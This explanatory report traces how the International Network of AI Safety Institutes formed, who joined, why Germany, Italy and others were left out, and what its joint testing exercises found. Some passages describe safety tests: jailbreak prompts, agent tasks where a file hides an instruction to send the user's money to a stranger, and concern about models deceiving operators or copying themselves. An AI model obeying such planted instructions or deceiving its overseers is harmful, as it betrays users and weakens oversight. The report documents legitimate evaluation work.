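# Who was admitted to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and which countries were left out

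## How the network was formed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare ways of testing AI models, publish guidance on testing and have run some tests together. Kenya is the only African member, and India, China and Brazil are not members. The governments that signed the network's founding text in May 2024 differed slightly from those that met six months later.

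### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government or government-backed body that researches and tests the risks of advanced AI systems. Britain set up the first one. The Prime Minister announced it on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee. The government launched it on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which the UK government published that day, said the institute would take over from the Frontier AI Taskforce, a four-month-old government team. It would test frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time) before and after their release.

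The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper for Parliament, gives the longest account of the reasons for wanting such a body. AI companies did their own safety research, but to no common standard, and most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, where nobody else could verify the results. Some tests also require secret information. Testers have to know a good deal about chemical and biological weapons to judge whether a model would help somebody acquire one, and the government argued that only states could run evaluations of that kind. Both points reflected a more basic concern that ministers could hardly regulate a technology they did not understand.

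The institute's evaluators were to assess capabilities that could help a criminal or an attacker, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and signs that a system might escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself. The institute would also do basic research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The UK government said the institute was "not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

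The United States announced its own institute at the same summit. TIME reported that both governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate cutting-edge models for themselves. The American institute sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The established institutes were small, with some 20 to 30 staff and budgets of around $10 million a year, though Britain's budget was much larger, at about £50 million.

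### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The institutes first cooperated through bilateral agreements. By the day of its launch, the British institute had agreed partnerships with its American counterpart and the government of Singapore, and in April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on close collaboration between their institutes. Under bilateral agreements, however, every new institute has to negotiate with every other. CSIS treated a network as the logical next step because members could divide up the research and stop duplicating one another's work.

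South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), hereafter the Seoul Statement, which declared a shared ambition to build an international network. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network's launch at the summit. British ministers were a little more careful in the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, where they presented the agreement as a commitment to work together towards a launch. Their description is better, since the Seoul Statement contains no list of members, no meeting date and nothing about who would run the network.

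NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) is dated 18 September 2024. The Commerce and State departments said that they would host the network's first meeting in November, and the full release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), named ten "initial members". The table lists all ten, with the body that each had, or did not yet have, when CSIS surveyed them in the weeks before the meeting.

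| Member | Institute or equivalent at the time of the CSIS survey |
|---|---|
| Australia | None; the government had not clearly said whether it would create one |
| Canada | Plans for an institute, with a pledge of C$50 million in April 2024 |
| European Union | The AI safety unit of the EU AI Office |
| France | No official institute; a model-evaluation programme run by two public research bodies |
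| Japan | Institute within the Information Technology Promotion Agency |
| Kenya | None; the government had not clearly said whether it would create one |
| Republic of Korea | Institute in preparation at a state-funded electronics research body |
| Singapore | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| United Kingdom | Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
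| United States | Institute within NIST |

Germany and Italy were among the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement in May but not among the ten members listed in September. Kenya was listed without having signed. As the right-hand column shows, at least two governments joined the network without having an AI safety institute or having promised one. The September release allowed for this by inviting experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", a much easier requirement to meet.

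The members met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to the official dates. (CSIS, writing beforehand, gave the dates as 21 and 22 November.) The United States became the network's first chair. In a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Commerce described a technical working meeting on three subjects: the risks of synthetic content such as faked images, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other products), and methods of risk assessment. The members also had the results of a first, small joint test to discuss.

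AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network also took part in the meeting, so a government could send people to at least one meeting without being a member.

The organisers also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The money came from individual funders rather than a shared budget: the American aid agency, Australia's national science agency, the South Korean government, two philanthropies and a fund that AI developers support.

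### A forum without powers

In their mission statement of 21 November, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The heads of institutes and offices made these commitments, using the words "plan" and "intend". The statement is not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it, and a member that keeps its test results to itself breaks no rule because members agreed to share them only "as appropriate".

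The network cannot regulate anyone, and most of its members' institutes have no regulatory power at home either. CSIS reviewed the institutes' stated functions and found one exception, the EU AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act. That authority comes from European law and applies to companies that operate in the European market; membership in the network does not extend it. The Seoul Statement does not cover leadership or voting within the network, and CSIS concluded that members worked by consensus, or by each opting in to what it liked, because they had not arranged any other way to make decisions. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed governance, structure and the frequency of meetings among the matters still open for discussion in San Francisco.

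Membership therefore mattered less in at least one respect. The network set no binding rules, so governments outside it lost no vote on them. If they lost anything, it was access to expertise and influence over how others test AI systems. That influence could still grow, because regulators tend to borrow existing methods. CSIS thought the EU AI Office might draw on the network's work if that work matured before May 2025, the office's legal deadline for its codes of practice on the most capable models.

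### New names in 2025

The two institutes that had led the way both changed their names within a few months of the San Francisco meeting. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with his department's statement in the same release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias and discrimination had been among its evaluation priorities in November 2023. The social part of the original programme shrank, while the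 security work continued much as before.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* (2025) lists several things that stayed the same. CAISI remained inside NIST, relied on voluntary agreements with developers, and tested models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The Biden administration had already set up a taskforce under the institute in November 2024 to test models for such national security risks. Lutnick added the tasks of assessing the AI systems of "adversaries", including for possible hidden backdoors, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign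 governments, although one of CAISI's partners in the network, the EU AI Office, is a foreign regulator.

Neither government left the network. In the first week of December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting of the members in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. There the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its title and took its present name. The UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, described the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. British officials said the new name reflected the network's stronger focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. The name also suited two leading members that no longer used the word "safety" for their own institutes, though neither government gave that as a reason. The ten members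 stayed the same.

The two governments have since described the network differently. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) referred to building trust in AI and to internationally recognised ways to measure it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which covered the same results, credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, about seven months before CAISI had that name. NIST also said that the United States was taking part to advance technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims do not bind the other nine members, but they are relevant to which countries the United States would welcome.

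### The network in 2026

The February 2026 publication listed points the members agreed on, for example that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, report uncertainty and account for different languages and cultures. The members planned to meet next at the India AI Impact Summit, although India was not a member.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Around the same time, they completed their first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It is a manual for independent evaluators on running automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. The members left out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model makes people better at dangerous tasks, and the problems specific to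 testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The next round will pay particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

According to that post, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security had each contributed a paper on evaluation methods. Neither country had an institute when the American departments named them as members in September 2024.

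Both July publications list the same ten members as the September 2024 announcement. Nobody had joined or left in almost two years, even though the members had been described as "initial". The coordinator had not changed either. In February the UK AISI had described the role as one for 2026, while the December announcement had not said how long it would last or who might follow. That summer, the Prime Minister transferred responsibility for the British institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, as part of a reorganisation set out in the department's *Machinery of Government changes*.

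## What the founding documents required, and who was on the first list

The Seoul Statement, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024, is about a page long and does not use the word "member". Only its last paragraph touches on who might belong to the network. There the signatories declared an ambition to develop a network "among key partners", without defining a key partner. They may have meant themselves, any government they already worked with closely, or any government whose help the science of AI safety would need. China, which has advanced AI developers, would have a strong case under the last reading. The signatories could choose between these readings, so a government outside the group could not use the phrase to claim a place.

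The opening paragraph comes a little closer to a test. In it, the signatories affirmed cooperation "based in openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Those terms would count against a government that kept its methods and findings to itself or had nothing to share in return. A strict reading of reciprocity would have been awkward for Australia and Kenya, which joined without having an institute or having promised one. But the signatories did not specify how much a partner had to give, or by when. They also qualified their own commitments to share information about models ("as appropriate") and to exchange evaluations and data sets ("where appropriate").

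The signatories also praised the creation of "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". Such an institution could do research or testing, or only write guidance, so a standards office that had never tested a model would fit the description, as would a publicly funded university centre. The phrase excludes private bodies, such as AI companies and charities without state support, but does little to distinguish one government from another. It would even cover some Chinese bodies. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a commentary written shortly before the San Francisco meeting, named the state-backed research institution Shanghai AI Lab and a think tank inside China's industry ministry that evaluates AI models. In any case, the signatories only commended such institutions and did not write that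 a country needed one to take part.

The statement's signatories listed "the promotion of appropriate research security practices" as a possible joint step, not as a condition for joining. A government that feared leaks could still have cited it against a candidate with weak computer security or close ties to a rival.

Much of the selection took place before anyone drew up a list of members. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) counted 27 countries besides Australia at the Seoul summit, plus the EU. Only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement. The ten, all rich, were the members of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The British government did not explain in the statement or the accompanying press release why these governments signed and the others at the summit did not.

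### American and British descriptions of the network

On the day of the signing, the American and British governments each described the future network in a press release, and their descriptions do not match. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* described a network of safety institutes and similar state-backed scientific bodies "focused on AI safety and committed to international cooperation". This is closer to a membership criterion than anything in the Seoul Statement. A general research agency would have had some trouble showing that it focused on AI safety, and an industry ministry would have had more difficulty still.

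Raimondo, the commerce secretary, added her own political standard. She wrote of cooperation with "our allies" and wanted the rules for AI "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". She was describing who should write the rules, not who could join the network, but an American government with that aim seems unlikely to have welcomed China as a member. The Seoul Statement does not use the word "allies" or mention societies that uphold human rights, so the other signatories had not agreed to such a political test.

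The American release also gives some idea of how the list came about. The network was to build on partnerships the American institute had already announced with the institutes of Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and with the European AI Office. The United States and these five partners made up six of the eventual ten members. The department did not invite other governments to apply.

The UK government used a narrower description. It said the agreement would bring together publicly backed institutions "similar to the UK's AI Safety Institute", and gave the American, Japanese and Singaporean ones as examples. Taken literally, this would have produced a very small network, because the British institute had £100 million of initial funding and few governments had anything like it. Several of the governments that signed that day had no similar body. The British wording makes much more sense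 as a description of the network's core than as a condition of entry.

By September 2024 the American departments had relaxed their wording. They now accepted an "equivalent government-backed scientific office" in place of an institute, and no longer required the office to focus on AI safety. They kept Raimondo's political language in the phrase "our allies and like-minded partners". The only thing the U.S. Department of Commerce said all ten members had done was express "a shared ambition to advance the science of AI safety" and recognise the importance of international coordination. If that was enough to join, almost any government could have qualified. Nine members had done both by signing the Seoul Statement. The department did not explain how Kenya, the tenth, had done so, or why the organisers had added it.

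Outside observers had assumed that the signatories would be the members, which was a reasonable reading of the Seoul Statement but wrong about three countries. The network left out Germany and Italy, which had signed, and included Kenya, which had not. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), published in the month of the American announcement, proposed that the institutes and similar bodies of the original Seoul signatories use the network to agree standards for themselves. It acknowledged that such a group's reach might look limited, but predicted that other countries would copy its standards because of the institutes' reputation, much as companies and governments elsewhere often follow EU rules.

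### The mission statement

In November 2024, the members described themselves again, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". A mandate is slightly more than backing. A university centre with a state grant is government-backed, but it has a mandate only if its government has given it the job. The wording would exclude a country whose government had made nobody responsible for AI safety, but that country could quickly qualify by assigning the work to an existing office.

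The members also called their institutes and offices "technical organisations", which would exclude a foreign ministry. Adan and her colleagues likewise expected most participants at the San Francisco meeting to be technical and scientific staff, not diplomats. As a requirement for admission, the description would have excluded Australia, which was on the list but later took part through a government department of industry.

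The mission statement is ambiguous about whether the members are organisations or countries. In it, the heads of the institutes and offices wrote that they had come together "to collaborate as Network Members", which suggests that the members are organisations. The American announcement had listed countries and the EU as members, and most later official lists do the same. The distinction matters because a country without a suitable organisation cannot belong if the members are organisations, but if they are countries, a government can join first and decide later which office to send, as Australia did.

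Inclusion was one of the four priorities in the mission statement. The members planned to involve countries from every region, whether rich or poor. They would pass on technical tools and information to these countries "where appropriate", and they hoped this would help more people take part in "the science and practice of AI safety". They did not promise to admit more countries to the network, so they could keep their commitment by giving a government tools and letting it attend an event without ever making it a member. An excluded country could therefore cite the inclusion priority when asking for help, but it would be a rather weak basis for requesting membership.

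### Later descriptions of the members

When the network changed its name in December 2025, the UK government opened its press release by describing the members as "representing major global economies", most likely to make the meeting sound important. Economic size cannot have been a criterion for membership, because Kenya is not a major economy on any usual ranking, while China, India and Germany have larger economies than most of the members but no seats of their own.

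In July 2026 the UK AISI described the members by their expertise rather than their countries' wealth, writing of agreement "between institutes with leading expertise in the field". Expertise would be a demanding condition for membership, and someone would have to judge it. The description fits some members much better than others, since two of them had not promised to set up an institute when they joined.

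The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, issued its guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the same month. The document states that businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it" would need good measurement science and competent evaluators. The guidance is not limited to member countries, and an evaluator in Brazil or Nigeria can follow it as easily as one in Canada, but governments outside the network had no part in writing it.

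### No procedure for joining

None of these texts contains an application route, a vote on new members or a minimum level of staff, money or expertise. They also don't provide for a member to leave or for the others to suspend one. Before the first meeting, Adan and colleagues wrote that the network had no "formally articulated procedures for determining eligibility or making decisions", and they thought it was better regarded as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. They saw some advantage in this, because members could still design the structure as they liked. They also pointed out that if the rules were written down, a government might find that its formal status was lower than it had expected.

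The San Francisco meeting was the obvious occasion to set an admission procedure. The U.S. Department of Commerce had put governance and structure on the agenda, but the mission statement that the members adopted there covers neither. The official accounts of the meetings in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 contain no admission procedure either, and the British government did not mention handling requests to join when it described its new role as coordinator. The members may have agreed on a procedure in private, but then a government that wanted to join would have had no way to find out what it had to do.

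*Safer together*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommended that the network set up a secretariat to manage the admission of members and draft terms of reference, the document in which a body usually sets out its purpose and rules, among other tasks. The article considered rotating the secretariat among members, basing it permanently in one country, or placing it inside an organisation such as the United Nations or the OECD. A secretariat inside one member's government would probably find it harder to argue for admitting a country which that government distrusted.

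Without an admission procedure, the decision falls to the members' usual practice, which CSIS had described as consensus or opting in. Opting in works well for joint projects, since uninterested members can stay out, but it does not work for admissions, because every member will have to deal with the newcomer. That leaves consensus, which lets a single member block a candidate without giving a reason. No document confirms that the members would decide admissions this way, but if they did, it would be enough to explain why a country on bad terms with any one of them might not ask to join.

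Voluntary technical bodies can publish entry rules, as NIST, the parent agency of the American institute, does for its AI Consortium. The consortium is a domestic group of more than 280 organisations, including companies, non-profits and local governments, that develops guidelines for measuring AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), an organisation applies by sending a letter of interest, and NIST reviews the letters at regular intervals, probably twice a year. Applicants must be able to contribute expertise, products, data or models. When NIST widened the consortium's scope in May 2026, it required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the change. The network has no comparable public rules, though a government's application to ten others may raise diplomatic difficulties that a company's application to an American agency does not.

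### Germany, Italy and France

The first list consisted of the signatories of the Seoul Statement, minus Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. CSIS had regarded Germany and Italy as potential members because they had signed, and reported that Kenya would "instead" be the final member at that stage. The word suggests a swap, but neither the American announcement nor the mission statement mentions a fixed number of places.

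Adan and her colleagues noted that Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. This makes some sense, because the European AI Office is responsible for advanced AI models across the whole EU, and 27 separate seats would have been too many for a network of this size. For the rest of the world, Adan and her colleagues suggested that it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join, and that regional institutes could represent many countries at once, as the EU did for Germany and Italy.

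The logic fails for France. Like Germany, France is in the EU, but it also has its own seat. The organisers evidently either had no rule against representing an EU country twice or made an exception for France.

In May 2024, France's national metrology laboratory and its national research institute for digital science, Inria, announced a joint programme to develop tests for general-purpose AI models. CSIS treated this as a possible forerunner of an official institute. France also had an AI safety partnership with Britain. These are respectable reasons to give France a seat, but they cannot have been requirements, because Kenya's government also got a seat and CSIS found no comparable programme there.

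A simpler explanation is that France was about to host the next summit in the series, in Paris in February 2025. The American departments had said in September that the San Francisco meeting was meant to start technical cooperation before Paris, and it would have been odd to prepare for a summit without its host. This is an inference, since neither department gave it as the reason, but it explains better than the institutional wording why France got a seat and Germany and Italy did not. Germany and Italy also may not have wanted seats. Neither CSIS nor Adan and her colleagues reported that either government had asked for one or been refused.

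It is not quite clear what Germany and Italy lost. The members' own mission statement lists the European Commission, the EU's executive, where other documents list the European Union. The seat therefore belongs to Commission officials, and German and Italian government experts have no automatic place. In May, Raimondo had mentioned the AI Office's "scientific components and affiliates", which left room for the Commission to bring in people from national bodies if it chose to.

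France created its institute only after joining the network. In the autumn of 2024, CSIS guessed that the government might announce one at the Paris summit. By July 2026, France had the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA, from its French initials), which was contributing to the network's evaluation work.

### Australia

Australia signed the Seoul Statement in May 2024 and was on the first list of members in September. That autumn, CSIS still could not establish whether the Australian government intended to create an institute.

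Australia used the bodies it already had. Its national science agency, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), put A$2.2 million a year (about US$1.4 million) into research on the risks of synthetic content, and the American hosts counted this towards the funding they announced in San Francisco. CSIRO is plainly a government-backed scientific office, so it would qualify as equivalent to a safety institute under the September wording. It is doubtful that it would have qualified under the May wording, which specified a focus on AI safety, because AI safety is a small part of its work.

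It was the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), however, that reported on Australia's part in the network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver and promised to keep supporting its work, without mentioning an Australian institute. It said Australia and Canada had led the publication of a research agenda on AI-generated content, and that Australia had contributed to both parts of a joint testing exercise on AI agents. The technical work for that exercise came from CSIRO's data science arm, an AI institute at the University of New South Wales and two organisations outside government, Gradient Institute and Mileva Security Labs.

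Australia was a working member for months, apparently without a safety institute. It had a department to coordinate, a science agency with a budget, and researchers it could call on. This is good evidence that the members did not consider an institute necessary for joining or for doing useful work afterwards. It also weakens one defence of the small membership, that other countries had to build the right institution first. Many governments outside the network have a ministry, a science agency and some university AI researchers, and could have made a similar arrangement.

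Australia had signed in Seoul, an advantage that had nothing to do with institutions, and it was an old ally of the United States and Britain. The September phrase about allies and like-minded partners clearly applies to Australia, but the phrases about institutes and scientific offices apply only if read loosely.

### Budgets and staff

If the organisers had applied an unwritten standard of capacity, the members' resources should reflect it. CSIS collected figures in the autumn of 2024, partly from public documents and partly from private conversations with officials. Established institutes varied widely. The British institute's budget was about $65 million a year, more than six times the $10 million CSIS gave as typical for an established institute. The safety unit of the EU AI Office expected to have about 50 people, around twice the typical staff.

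Funding for other members was still only planned. The Biden administration had asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million in the 2025 budget for the American institute and for wider work on AI research, standards and testing. Canada had pledged about US$36 million but had not said over how many years, so the annual amount was unknown. The institutes of Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and the EU's unit, were still hiring staff and deciding their priorities. Australia and Kenya had no institute, and so no institute budget.

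Even the American institute, the network's first chair, had no permanent legal footing, so the members cannot have insisted on one. It existed by decision of the administration, and Congress had not yet given it a basis in law. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers wrote to Congress asking it to do so before the end of the year.

CSIS found more uniformity in what the members intended to do. It identified nine functions that an institute might have, and most members planned to concentrate on the same seven, including research, testing, publishing guidelines and promoting them abroad. CSIS saw this overlap as a strong basis for cooperation. It is weaker evidence that the network had a standard for entry, because CSIS compiled the list from public statements by institutes and officials, and a government outside the network could easily have announced the same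 seven functions.

Because of these differences, CSIS suggested that the American, British and Singaporean institutes could do more of the work for the time being, while members such as Kenya and Australia contributed in more specialised ways. It also asked whether the network would "remain a closed group of high-capacity countries" or admit any country that wished to join. The network was closed, at least in practice, but not all of its first members had high capacity. One could spend $65 million a year on testing AI, while two others had yet to decide whether to have an institute. Both CSIS and Adan and her colleagues proposed tying future membership to capacity, through a minimum standard or different tiers of membership. The members have not published a decision to adopt either.

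## What members did together, and what a seat did not give them

Between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025, the network's members ran three joint testing exercises, and in 2026 they published two pieces of advice for people who test AI models. A government outside the network can read almost all of this work. But it had no say in which models, languages and harms the members tested, and its staff missed the sessions where the testers worked out why their results differed.

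### Three institutes, one model

The first exercise was a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that its developer, Meta, lets anyone download. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed the topics as general academic knowledge, "closed-domain" hallucinations and multilingual ability. The first label was broader than the test itself, which according to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* was GSM8K, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of maths word problems for schoolchildren. For hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, the institutes used SQuAD2.0, in which a model answers questions about a passage of text that doesn't contain all the answers. For multilingual ability they used MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages.

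The testers knew the first two benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. They mainly wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same result, and at first the teams did not.

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, but Singapore recorded a score of 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. An institute working alone could easily have published the 89.9% figure. The teams instead exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two technical choices. These were the token limit, which can cut a model off before it reaches its result, and the parser, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text. If the parser misses a correct answer, the answer counts as wrong.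 Once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Its share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test setup.

The SQuAD2.0 scores, by contrast, differed because the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The test used the F1 measure, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gives). The British team used basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans had the model reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The American score is a better guide to what a skilled user could get out of the model, while the British one is probably closer to what a casual user would see.

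Only the American institute ran the multilingual benchmark. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had supplied the worked examples in English for every language. The low scores therefore reflect both the model's weakness in those languages and the effect of the English examples. Members who discussed the results thought native speakers could help make the comparison fairer, for instance by writing examples in each language. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no documented African role in analysing these results, although Kenya was already a member.

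### Ten languages and 6,000 translated prompts

The members took up the language problem in their second exercise. They presented a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part, and Britain led the cybersecurity part. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, while the United States only commented on the cybersecurity analysis.

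*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the multilingual part. The testers chose Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. They started from 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations so that they could test in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten. A third language model then graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and human annotators at the institutes checked the grades, overruling the model where they disagreed with it.

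On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, though Vij and colleagues did not say which model was which. Most languages scored slightly below English, but none by more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaks were the main weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, though, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. Vij and colleagues called the findings indicative, which seems right given that the testers ran the tests only once in most languages and had few annotators for each.

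The Japanese team's figures show how much the choice of grader can matter. Out of 400 Japanese responses from one model, the grading model marked 41 as unacceptable. Japanese-speaking annotators marked 81, including all of those 41. Automated grading alone would therefore have rated about 90% of the responses acceptable, compared with about 80% under human grading. Across the languages, the grading model and the annotators most often disagreed in this way about responses that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway. The grading model often marked these as acceptable because of the warning.

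Even an accurate translation can also spoil a test. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, judged the responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One of the intellectual property prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing copyright, but the request was harmless in Canada, so a grader who followed the original rules would have counted a helpful answer as a failure. In a set of 100 prompts, one such case changes the score by one point. Only someone who knows the place as well as the language would notice the problem, so it matters which countries' institutes take part.

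### Kiswahili and the tests of AI agents

In the second exercise, Kenya's staff graded the Kiswahili responses to the translated prompts and wrote the analysis for that language, but Kenya did not write any tests of its own. The staff found that the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. The models refused some requests outright in English but gave part of the harmful answer in Kiswahili before refusing. Other responses mixed the two languages, were entirely in English or repeated the prompt. In one case the grading model recorded "no refusal" for a response that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). Still, Kiswahili was not among the six languages in which the grading model disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time. Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement, at 18.9%, so grading could be at least as unreliable in a widely spoken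 language from a rich country.

In the third exercise, which the members completed in July 2025, Kenya did contribute tests. This time the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names every member except the United States as a participant.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how Singapore's part worked. The testers gave an agent a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for reading files, and examined every step it took. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent requests in which a file contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent could do harm by being careless, for example when a user asked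 it to post a list of tweets and one of them contained a password. The task lists add up to 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. The institutes translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. Most of the other tasks came from public benchmarks, some of which the testers had to adapt because they were designed for chatbots. Kenyan staff also translated the tasks into Kiswahili and annotated the results.

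The testers used two models as agents and two more as graders. According to Adan and colleagues, the graders disagreed with human annotators in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader, and in most risk categories the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This looks much worse than the second exercise, but the two are hard to compare because judging a whole sequence of actions is more difficult than judging one reply, and one grader's developer claimed support only for English. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust automated safety scores in these languages when no native speaker has checked them.

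### Who ran the models

A member could take part in an exercise without running a test. Adan and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each member had done, and the table gives their totals for the three exercises. The report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it, so the other seven members could have a recorded role in at most two exercises.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises led, fully or in part | Exercises in which it ran models |
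|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Republic of Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and supplied the guides for annotating the results. Kenya could add the risks it cared about, and its staff are listed as co-authors on both later reports, but the reports do not show that it could have repeated the tests alone. Canada was in much the same position, so national income alone cannot explain Kenya's role. Adan and colleagues said they could not tell whether either country had chosen its role. They also warned that the reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than that of other members.

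Countries outside the network had even less influence. The second and third exercises both covered Telugu, and the third also covered Hindi, although no Indian institution was a member. The members chose languages partly according to what their own staff could speak, and neither exercise covered Portuguese or any West African language. Brazil had no seat from which its government could offer translators and ask for Portuguese to be included.

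### Advice that anyone can use

The consensus document of February 2026 contains eight points of agreement, and several correspond to problems in the exercises. The members agreed that evaluators should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, which would have helped with the mismatch on GSM8K. They also agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use, the choice that led to the three scores on SQuAD2.0. Even evaluators on a small budget, they agreed, should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts. The remaining points are more general, such as reporting each evaluation separately and making the main findings clear to non-specialists.

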